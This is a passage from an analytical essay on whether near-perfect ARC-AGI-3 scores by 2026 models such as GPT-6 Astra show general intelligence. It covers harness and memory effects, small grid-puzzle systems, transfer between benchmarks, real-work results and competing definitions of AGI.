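*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, provides a cleaner comparison. Their Schema harness raised GPT-5.6's score on the same public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The result is somewhat inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, but the reruns are unlikely to account for most of the 82-point rise.

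Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program and plan with it. This method isn't specific to tu93 or any other game, and it would be good advice for a human scientist. But Zeng and colleagues chose it, and the ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to test whether a player can find a method without instructions. Part of the credit for the 95.35% score therefore belongs to Zeng and colleagues.

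Trying a harness on different games is an easy way to find out whether it contains knowledge of particular ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes such a test, carried out with Duke University. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategies in the harness didn't transfer to the unfamiliar game. The interface wasn't the obstacle, since the model could evidently read the screen and send valid moves.

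Extra tools don't guarantee a good result either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores on the public games from 5.2% to 100%, nearly all reported by the agents' own builders. The 5.2% belongs to an agent that ARC Prize set up in May 2026 with memory and the ability to run code. Two months later, an agent called Retrodict reached 99.9% at about a quarter of the cost. It requires each proposed rule to reproduce the game's recorded history before the agent makes another move. How an agent uses its tools clearly matters, but the list can't isolate the effect of a harness because the entries date from different months and don't all use the same model.

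### Whether the plain interface is fair

The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure a model's intelligence without also measuring the human intelligence that goes into software for a particular task. It therefore gives each model the same simple interface and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under these conditions.

There is a good case for this. Workers often have to resume a task after an interruption or hand it over to someone else, and competent ones leave notes that make this possible. A system that loses track of a small game unless someone saves all its reasoning might not cope with a job that lasts months. The Standard harness also lets outsiders see everything the model carries forward. With the adapter, they have to trust the company that the saved reasoning contains only what the model produced during the game.

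However, ARC Prize's policy is to try to use the same testing procedure for people and machines, and the Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each action, while human players can remember theirs. A person with amnesia so severe that they lost each train of thought within seconds would probably do badly at these games too, and their score would reveal little about how well they could reason. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

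An advocate of the plain interface could reply that amnesia damages a person's ability to learn, which is what the test measures. But in this case the test causes the amnesia. Astra's ordinary customers can use it with both memory features on, and the features have nothing to do with puzzles. For measuring how efficiently the model learns, the adapter seems to match human players' conditions better.

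The match with human testing conditions is imperfect. Human testers had no scratch pad and they forget things, whereas a model can reread the exact text of earlier screens and its own reasoning until compaction shortens it. Even the Standard harness, which puts the model at one severe disadvantage, gives it a written record of recent moves that people didn't have.

Astra did well despite that disadvantage. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The two figures come from different sets of games, and many testers gave up early, so this doesn't prove that Astra would beat an average person on the same games. But even if the adapter score is rejected altogether, Astra probably plays better than most members of the public while losing its private reasoning after every move. Someone who rejects that score can still deny that any model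 has mastered the games in the Standard harness, where the best score is Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

### What the label would attach to

The argument's conclusion is that "the model" is AGI, but "the model" could mean the weights alone, the weights with a memory, or a whole agent with tools.

If AGI is the ability to acquire skills, the weights alone are a poor candidate for it, because they don't change while Astra plays and so acquire none. Everything Astra has learned about a game is in its notes, its preserved reasoning and the summaries of older material. Frieder's (2026) competition entry, built on an open model and described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, also learns the games only through its context and its own files.

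Someone could still call the weights AGI on the grounds that they can learn when they have somewhere to store the results. Similarly, we still call a sleeping person intelligent. On this view, memory is a normal operating condition, like electricity, and the relevant score is the one the model gets with a good memory. In practice, this is much the same as calling the model with its memory AGI.

The contents of that memory need a limit, however. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the software company Agno, reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with its weights unchanged, scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Reading a manual is a legitimate way to learn, but GPT-5.6 had already explored the games, so the score isn't evidence that Gemini can learn an unfamiliar game by itself. For a score to belong to a model, the model should start each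 game with no knowledge of that game in its memory, and should fill the memory through its own play.

The question is hardest to answer when the model builds its own tools. Astra wrote its programs for the maze game tu93 in a set-up called PRO-LONG, in which ARC Prize gave it an isolated environment for running code. For each game, Astra wrote software to read the screen, represent the state of play, search for routes and plan moves. In longer runs, it produced small libraries of code for a single game.

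Unlike the manuals in Agno's experiment, these programs were Astra's own work. PRO-LONG gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra itself identified the need for a patrol solver and wrote one. Denying Astra credit for this would be strange, since inventing a tool for an unfamiliar problem is a good sign of intelligence in a person. But once the program exists, an ordinary computer does the searching, quickly and without mistakes. The human testers had no code interpreter, and ARC Prize says that PRO-LONG results show the combined performance of the model and its tools.

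Whether the combination counts as AGI depends on which part of the Foundation's definition one applies. People use tools to acquire many of their skills, so a system that is supposed to match the full human range should be allowed to use them too. But a test of whether it learns as efficiently as a human should give the human the same tools. A programmer with a laptop would be a fairer comparison for Astra in PRO-LONG than a member of the public with a keyboard and no notepad. That comparison would also measure programming skill, which is well outside the Core Knowledge that the games are meant to require.

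This difficulty doesn't apply to the official 99.9% score, because Astra got it without running any code. The score belongs to the model combined with a general-purpose memory, and any developer can use that combination through OpenAI's interface.

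## From success on the test to ability elsewhere

A model could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, with no outside help, and still be unable to learn much else. Calling a model AGI because of its ARC-AGI score therefore assumes that a system that learns these tasks as efficiently as people do can learn any skill a human can.

A counterexample would be a system that learns these tasks as well as people do but can't learn some ordinary human skill. A narrow system with a high score isn't necessarily a counterexample, because it may have got the score without learning efficiently. But such a system would still show that a high score requires little general ability, which makes the score weak evidence of AGI.

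### Small systems that solve grid puzzles

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers that stores its intermediate work. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates these numbers several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then revises the draft.

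This network can't read a sentence or hold a conversation. Researchers can train the same design on other kinds of puzzle, but they train a separate network for each kind. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a variant that scores 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 after 100,000 passes through its training puzzles. A larger related network, trained for twice as long, scores 53.8% and 16.0% with a single attempt per puzzle.

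The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor, probably learned something that applied to new puzzles rather than just memorising the public ones. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% when the Foundation tested it on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, down from a claimed 41% on public ones. A network that had memorised the public set could have fallen to 10% or less. The model scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

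CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts with random values and trains for about 20 minutes on only the puzzle to be solved. It is trained to find the shortest description of that puzzle. For example, a grid of 100 red cells takes less space to describe as "all red" than as a list of 100 colours. A rule that shortens the description of every example pair is likely to be the right one. CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

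CompressARC is an awkward case for the premise because it learns each puzzle from two or three examples and nothing else. That is very efficient by Chollet's definition, although Liao and Gu did build in some knowledge of grids, such as treating a rotated grid like the original. Yet nobody would expect CompressARC to learn French. A system can clearly learn one kind of task efficiently without being able to learn other kinds.

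A cheap system can also solve many of the puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learns from the training puzzles and from the evaluation puzzles with their answers hidden. It also scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

AlexNot uses no neural network. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it evolves short programs and prefers those that compress the examples best, with hand-written pattern detectors guiding the search. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks (13.33%) at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger also wrote a version that rediscovers known equations in physics, biology and business from noisy measurements. The method therefore has some generality, but AlexNot didn't learn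 to do science by solving grid puzzles; Case and Danger adapted it for that purpose.

The highest score for a small network comes from the 2026 competition. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Anyone can see the leaderboard, but its tasks are the semi-private ones that the Foundation uses to test commercial models.

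| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Small network trained for 67 cents | – | 44% | 7% | Vakde |
| AlexNot | no neural network | – | 13.33% | Case and Danger |
| 2026 competition model | 76 million | – | 35.69% | Faisal |

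Some general-purpose language models score lower on ARC-AGI-2 than the 76-million-parameter model, which only fills in grids. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%. ARC Prize lists Inkling, a language model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, at 36.5%, about one task more than the 76-million-parameter model solved. Ranking these systems by score would put the grid-filling model above Beam and Nemotron, which can write letters and fix software.

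These cases show that a system can get a respectable score on the grid puzzles without general ability. They don't refute the premise, which concerns systems that match people, because the small systems score well below the 60% that Vahdati and colleagues report for the average person on ARC-AGI-2. The small systems also work only on grid puzzles, where all the evidence is available from the start, so they don't show whether a narrow system could master the games.

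### What the best competition entries run on

A narrow program that solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 would be a much stronger case against inferring ability elsewhere from a high score. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, solved 91.25% of the private tasks. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this result earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Entries ran on four graphics processors and had 12 hours for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes each.

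Neither EconoTimes nor Faisal describes how Fields Model works. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but each term covers very different programs. The score is therefore hard to use as evidence about narrow systems. If Fields Model contains only software for grid puzzles, it shows that a program can beat the average person on ARC-AGI-2 without being able to do anything else, but it doesn't show this if it runs on a general language model.

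At least one other top entry does run on a general language model. Frieder's system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which anyone can download. Several copies of an agent separately write and test programs for a puzzle, and another agent checks the results and revises the answers. To fit the model onto the competition's hardware, Frieder removed some of its parts and stored the rest with less precision. The same model scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the games contest, where it kept files of confirmed and rejected ideas about each game.

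Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is not a narrow system. Frieder gives its size as 176 billion parameters, while *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives 125 billion, of which the model uses 6 billion for each piece of text. Frieder specialised it somewhat, using weights with extra training by trial and error for one chosen entry in each contest, but much of what the model could do came from its general training.

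Nguyen and Trinh compared three models under the competition's limits, so their results help to show whether general training is useful:

| Model | What it does | Semi-private ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC 4B | Outputs grids only | 33.06% (average of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General reasoning | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | General reasoning | 56.67% |

The two general models beat the specialist. Nguyen and Trinh also wrote a program that generated 95,993 practice tasks from 12,000 rules, but training on these tasks did not improve the specialist's average. The general models had far more parameters, so size may explain some of their lead. The software around a model also made a large difference. Frieder's entry used the same base model as Nguyen and Trinh's and scored 30 points more.

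Tufa Labs and Fields Model took the top two places in both 2026 contests, in opposite order. This suggests that methods that work on the puzzles also help with the games, or at least that the same people are good at writing programs for both. It is weak evidence that the programs themselves generalise, because the teams could adapt them to each format.

There is clear evidence that narrow systems can solve about a third of ARC-AGI-2, but not that they can solve nearly all of it. At least some of the best-scoring systems use general language models. This fits the view that general ability helps, but doesn't show that the test requires it.

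### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also solve a puzzle without finding the rule its designer intended. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues studied this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles that each test one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked models, including OpenAI's o3, for the output grid and the rule behind it. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

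Suppose every example in a puzzle shows one shape inside another, and the output keeps only the outer one. The intended rule is "delete the inner shape". If the inner shape also has fewer cells in every example, "delete the shape with fewer cells" gives the same outputs. But if a solid 5 by 5 block sits inside a 7 by 7 frame, the block has 25 cells and the frame has 24, so the second rule deletes the frame instead of the block.

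Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text. But even the best models' rules were often shortcuts of this kind, and they captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. A text grid also contains patterns that a person looking at colours can't see, such as one colour's digit being larger than another's.

With images, by contrast, accuracy fell sharply, but many of the models' rules were still the intended ones, which the models failed to apply correctly. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look better or worse at abstract reasoning than it is.

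*PotARCin* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid on 87.6% of tasks, but it passed all five further checks, which tested whether it had grasped the rule, on only 37.6%. Passing all five is demanding, because a model that passed each check 82% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only about 37% of the time.

These findings matter for the premise because a shortcut is less likely than the intended rule to work in a new setting. They don't show that the models learned nothing, and the rule a person or model states isn't always the one that produced the answer. The findings also predate GPT-6. A wrong rule is less likely to succeed in the games, because later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in new ways, and a player relying on it will probably waste moves or get stuck.

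### From the puzzles to the games

The three ARC-AGI versions allow a simple test of transfer because they share a designer, coloured grids and the Core Knowledge restriction. If skill at the puzzles in the first two versions reflected a broad ability to learn, models that did well on them should also have done fairly well on the games in the third.

GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, using the Standard harness. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but more than nine times as high on ARC-AGI-3, at 72.44%. ARC Prize's results list doesn't identify the harness used for Inkling 2 Small or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the three ARC-AGI-3 scores may not be comparable.

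Some of GPT-5.6's difficulty came from the set-up, since it did considerably better with OpenAI's memory settings. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% on the public games with an agent that makes the model state a prediction with every batch of actions. The model evidently had much of the ability the games require, but it didn't organise that ability into a working method until people gave it one, and a person who is good at puzzles usually needs less help.

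*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3, where the model receives each picture as thousands of numbers. If so, scores may have risen during 2026 partly because models got better at reading number grids, a skill with few uses elsewhere.

Despite these examples, models that score higher on ARC-AGI-2 generally score higher on ARC-AGI-3 too. The full list contains 19 models, dated from July to November 2026, that have scores on both tests. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

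A high correlation can arise just because both measures increase with a third factor. Among children aged four to fourteen, taller ones tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Newer models likewise tend to be better at everything. But the correlation is also about 0.89 among the six models from September 2026, which are nearly the same age. Six models is a very small sample, and the mixture of harnesses may exaggerate the relationship, since some of the strongest models had the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 did not.

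The correlation is lopsided. None of the eight models that scored below 80% on the puzzles scored more than about 10% on the games, while the 11 models above 80% scored anywhere from 2.55% to 100%. Whatever the puzzles measure seems useful for the games, and perhaps necessary for language models, but it is far from sufficient.

Success on one ARC-AGI test only loosely predicts success on the next, so success on the games probably doesn't guarantee the ability to learn carpentry or nursing. The games do cover more than the puzzles did, including exploration and choosing a goal, so they may predict more. Determining how much more would require results from tests and tasks outside the series.

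### Whether one ability lies behind many scores

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that predicts part of their score on every test. If language models had a strong general factor, a high ARC-AGI score would suggest high scores on other tests.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) looked for a general intelligence factor in two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 models and the other with 88. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and instead found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

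Neither analysis included ARC-AGI. The "ARC" test in the larger of Ilić's leaderboards was the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. Both analyses used models from 2023 or earlier, and many of the 1,232 models were variants of the same few base models. A factor can also reflect how much data and computing power a developer used, which would raise scores on many tests together even without a single underlying ability to learn.

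Among language models trained on broad text, a high ARC-AGI score may well go with high scores on other tests. This pattern does not extend to small ARC systems such as the Tiny Recursive Model, which its developer trained for these puzzles alone. Similarly, a vocabulary test is a decent guide to someone's general ability if they learned the words through ordinary reading, but a much poorer one if they spent a year memorising a dictionary.

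GPT-6 Astra also improved on other benchmarks, but by less than on the games. Its score on AutomationBench, the test of professional tasks, was a little over twice GPT-5.6's, while its score on ARC-AGI-3 was about eight times as high even when both models used the same harness. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, but the game scores alone would exaggerate how much more useful the new model was.

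Since then the opposite has happened, and OpenAI's models have improved elsewhere while their ARC-AGI-3 score could hardly rise. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 roughly tied with Fable. Closing that five-point gap would be about four months of progress at the index's earlier rate of 14 points a year. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 99.95% to the maximum of 100%.

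GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78% on games that ordinary people can finish, but OpenAI pointed out that it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that closed loops can cover a network so that every link lies on exactly two of them, provided that no single link holds the network together. A model's abilities can therefore be very uneven, even if they share a general factor.

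### Real work

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, since they are deterministic and closed-ended. Deterministic means that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who has seen a key open a door once can rely on it. Closed-ended means that each level has a fixed goal and the game registers when the player reaches it.

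Much human work lacks both features. A nurse may give two patients the same drug and see different reactions, and may have to choose between keeping a patient comfortable and keeping them alert. A teacher may not find out for years whether a lesson worked. To learn in these conditions, people have to tell chance from cause and decide what to aim for, and the games test neither skill in this form.

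The games are also short. People who finish one typically do so in minutes, but they can spend months on a project and years learning a trade. Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a job has 40 stages and a worker gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A worker who notices and fixes mistakes will do better, so in long jobs the ability to recover from mistakes may matter as much as accuracy.

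METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this more directly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and recorded which tasks each model completed. It then estimated the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time, and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, these were a little under an hour and about 15 minutes. Models have become far better at long tasks since then, but the gap between the two figures shows why an employer can't yet rely on a model for a task just because it sometimes succeeds at it.

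OpenAI has published more recent figures on its own research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) without help in October, up from 23% in March. Over roughly the same months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100%. The agents' success rate on research tasks doubled, but they still failed to complete more than half of them unaided.

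Success also depended heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably avoid those they expect the agents to fail, so the agents might do worse on a random sample of the company's work.

OpenAI's model beats people at learning games, but its agents fail at much of what the company's own employees do. This gap doesn't disprove the premise, because the premise is about what a system can learn. A new engineer would also fail at many of these tasks in the first week, and then improve. OpenAI's figures cover completed tasks, not how quickly an agent improves when it gets the same coaching and practice as a new employee. Comparing their rates of improvement would test the premise far more directly than another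 benchmark score would.

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning models can reliably automate a field if the training data covers the knowledge it requires and there is a way to check the results. They added that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way, and called the fields that meet both conditions relatively narrow in a global context. Their account explains the unevenness in OpenAI's results fairly well, if some research tasks are easier to check than others.

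It also fits the most impressive evidence of transfer. Faisal reports that the competition's organisers pointed to two mathematical results from 2026: OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. They say that such work uses the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. These proofs are far harder than any ARC game, so the models' abilities clearly extend beyond small coloured grids.

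But mathematics shares the features of the games that the Foundation identified as limits. A proof has a fixed goal, its rules never change, and a computer can check the result. Success in mathematics supports the claim that AI systems can do well wherever those conditions hold, which includes a great deal of valuable work. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they can learn any human skill, because people develop many skills without those conditions.

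### Can any benchmark measure generality?

Some researchers reject the idea of a general benchmark. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare such tests to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold only an arbitrary selection, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper's main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers had treated both as measures of general progress, though each was a limited collection that particular people had put together for specific reasons.

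Chollet designed ARC-AGI partly to avoid this problem, by testing how well a system learns something new rather than trying to include every skill. But the objection still applies to the choice of new tasks, which the designers limited to those that fit on a grid, need only Core Knowledge and take a person minutes. Nobody has a list of all human skills from which to draw a fair sample, and few of those skills resemble ARC games.

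Suppose a model succeeds at all 55 semi-private games, and treat those games as independent random draws from a very large pool of similar games. If the model's true failure rate on that pool were 5.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at all 55, since 0.947^55 ≈ 0.05. We can therefore be fairly confident that it would fail at no more than about one in 19 further games from the pool. The calculation puts no limit on its failure rate at cooking or diplomacy, because those tasks are not in that pool.

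ARC-AGI compares well with many other benchmarks in some respects. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined and measured the abilities they claimed to test. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Chollet did explicitly define what he wanted to measure, and the Foundation tests its tasks on people and keeps many of them hidden.

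ARC-AGI is more typical in its statistics, because the Foundation normally reports a single run. Nguyen and Trinh repeatedly ran identical versions of their small grid model, and the scores on the semi-private puzzles had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Commercial models may vary less or more, but GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 differ by 0.8 points on ARC-AGI-2, or one task, which is no reason to think the newer model is better at learning.

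A defender of ARC-AGI can accept most of this criticism and still argue that a test can provide evidence about skills it doesn't include. Doctors learn something about a patient's general health from how fast the patient walks, although walking is only one activity. This kind of inference depends on whether scores tend to rise with wider ability in the group being tested. The correlations suggest that this is true to some extent of language models with broad training, but it plainly isn't true of systems built to solve grids.

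The strength of the evidence depends partly on whether one thinks the models that already have high scores are AGI. Six of the 19 models with scores on both tests are above 95% on the games. If none of the 19 is AGI, about 32% of these non-AGI models reached that level, so a similar score from another model drawn from the same group would raise the odds of AGI by a factor of about three at most (1 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 3.1). Odds of 1 to 20 would become about 3 to 20, or a probability of 13%.

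The factor would be larger for someone who thinks some of the six may be AGI, because fewer high scores would then come from systems that aren't. But that person needs a reason other than the score for thinking so. Case and Danger describe the original test more modestly, as a check for "the bare minimum level of fluid general intelligence". They compare it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers long used as a first test for image recognition. Failing to read those digits is a sign of a serious problem in a vision system, but a system can read them perfectly and still be unable to recognise a face.

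## What counts as AGI, and which definitions a score could meet

The argument's fifth premise is that a model able to learn any human skill would be AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI that way, so the premise is true for anyone who accepts its definition. Other people define AGI by the value of the work a system can do, or by how its mental abilities compare with a person's. Under those definitions, the fifth premise may be false even if the other four are true.

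The term "AGI" caught on without a test for what qualifies, so its history doesn't settle what counts as AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, traces the term to a 1997 article on military automation by the physicist Mark Gubrud, which almost nobody noticed. In the early 2000s, researchers needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later devised the universal intelligence measure with Marcus Hutter and co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

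### Five definitions

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means that a model finishes the benchmark's unfamiliar games in about as few moves as the people who set the baseline. This is some evidence that the model would quickly learn other tasks with fixed rules and clear goals, but the benchmark doesn't test most human skills.

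OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about results, so outperforming people at accountancy counts equally whether a system learned it from a trillion documents or a single textbook.

"Most" is ambiguous here because work can be counted in hours, wages or occupations, and the Charter doesn't specify which. Whether a program qualifies also depends on how much work is physical. A program that outperformed people at all non-physical work would qualify if 40% of paid work were physical, but not if 60% were.

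An ARC-AGI-3 score is almost no evidence of how well a model can do paid work. In October 2026, EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included no result on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. OpenAI did report that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6. Using a computer is closer to office work than solving a maze is, but it is only part of what the Charter's definition of AGI covers.

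Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, replaced the single finishing line with a grid in *Levels of AGI*. One side of the grid separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side grades performance:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
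- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A general system is assigned a level if it performs at that level on most of the tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may be superhuman at some things and poor at others. The 2023 paper already classed ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI". Under this scheme, asking whether GPT-6.2 is AGI is less useful than asking which level it has reached. A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score shows high performance on a narrow set of tasks and is evidence that the model can learn new skills, which is one component of generality. The score can't establish the model's level, because that depends on its performance on most other cognitive tasks.

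*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses a psychological theory of human abilities to divide this into ten areas worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories.

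ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests on-the-spot reasoning and, to a lesser extent, working memory and vision. A model that improved from five points to ten in reasoning would gain only five points out of 100. The total can also hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia. Such a model could still get 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because the harness keeps the model's notes during a game and the next game doesn't require them. Huxiu notes that Astra discarded its inventive shorthand after each task instead of building on it.

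Google DeepMind published another framework in March 2026, again with Legg as a co-author. As Huxiu describes it, the framework divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and self-control), problem solving and social cognition. Testers compare a system with ordinary people on each faculty to produce a profile of the system. The company offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties it thought needed them most.

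Huxiu reports that, when assessed with the framework, current models were ahead of most people in mathematics, factual memory and recognising patterns, but behind in learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and understanding social situations. Astra's result is relevant to learning from new experience, since the games require it, though only for as long as a game lasts. The result provides no information about social understanding.

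| Definition | What a 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 establishes | What it supports | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation | Human-level action efficiency on these games | Fast learning of other tasks with fixed rules and clear goals | Most human skills |
| OpenAI's Charter | Nothing about paid work | Some ability to cope with unfamiliar software | Performance in most occupations |
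| *Levels of AGI* | High performance on a narrow set of tasks | Ability to learn new skills | The level reached on most other tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Strong reasoning within the games | A high mark in one area of ten | Knowledge, long-term memory, hearing |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | Learning and problem solving within the games | Better marks for learning, reasoning and executive functions | Social cognition, lasting memory |

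The definitions also compare machines with different groups of people. The Foundation's baseline comes from members of the public playing a game for the first time, while *Levels of AGI* uses adults who already have the relevant skill. A model that plays better than the median newcomer might be only average among people who play puzzle games every day. The Charter presumably uses people who do the work for a living, which for a job like surgery sets a much higher standard than a random sample of the population would.

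### The same abilities, different verdicts

A system that starts with little knowledge but learns any skill as fast as a bright eighteen-year-old would immediately meet the Foundation's definition. It would not yet meet the Charter's, because it couldn't do most paid work better than the people who do it now.

A rival company builds a system from an enormous archive of recorded work. It outperforms people in most occupations, but it needs a hundred thousand examples to learn a new kind of job that a person could learn with a week of training. This system meets the Charter's definition of AGI but not the Foundation's. Two observers could agree on every test result for both systems and still disagree about which one is AGI.

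However, meeting the Foundation's definition could help a system meet the Charter's. The quick learner could train for one occupation after another, and because it is software, the company could copy it and train the copies at the same time. It might meet the Charter's definition within a few years. The archive-trained system could not reach the Foundation's definition by training on more recorded work, which would make it more skilled but not a faster learner. This is a reason to care about learning efficiency even if one is mainly interested in the economy.

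Astra is a real, if milder, example. In the Standard harness it scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3. But Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra lost about 80 points on GDPval-AA v2, a test by Artificial Analysis that rates models' work on economically valuable tasks. The rating is an Elo score, as used in chess, and under the usual formula an 80-point gap means that the older model's work would win about 61% of direct comparisons.

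Two people using different definitions could disagree about progress towards AGI without either being wrong about the model. Someone using the Foundation's definition would see a large step between July and September, while someone using the Charter's would find the evidence mixed, because Astra also gained about 80 points on a separate test of long professional projects, according to TNW.

### The dispute of September 2026

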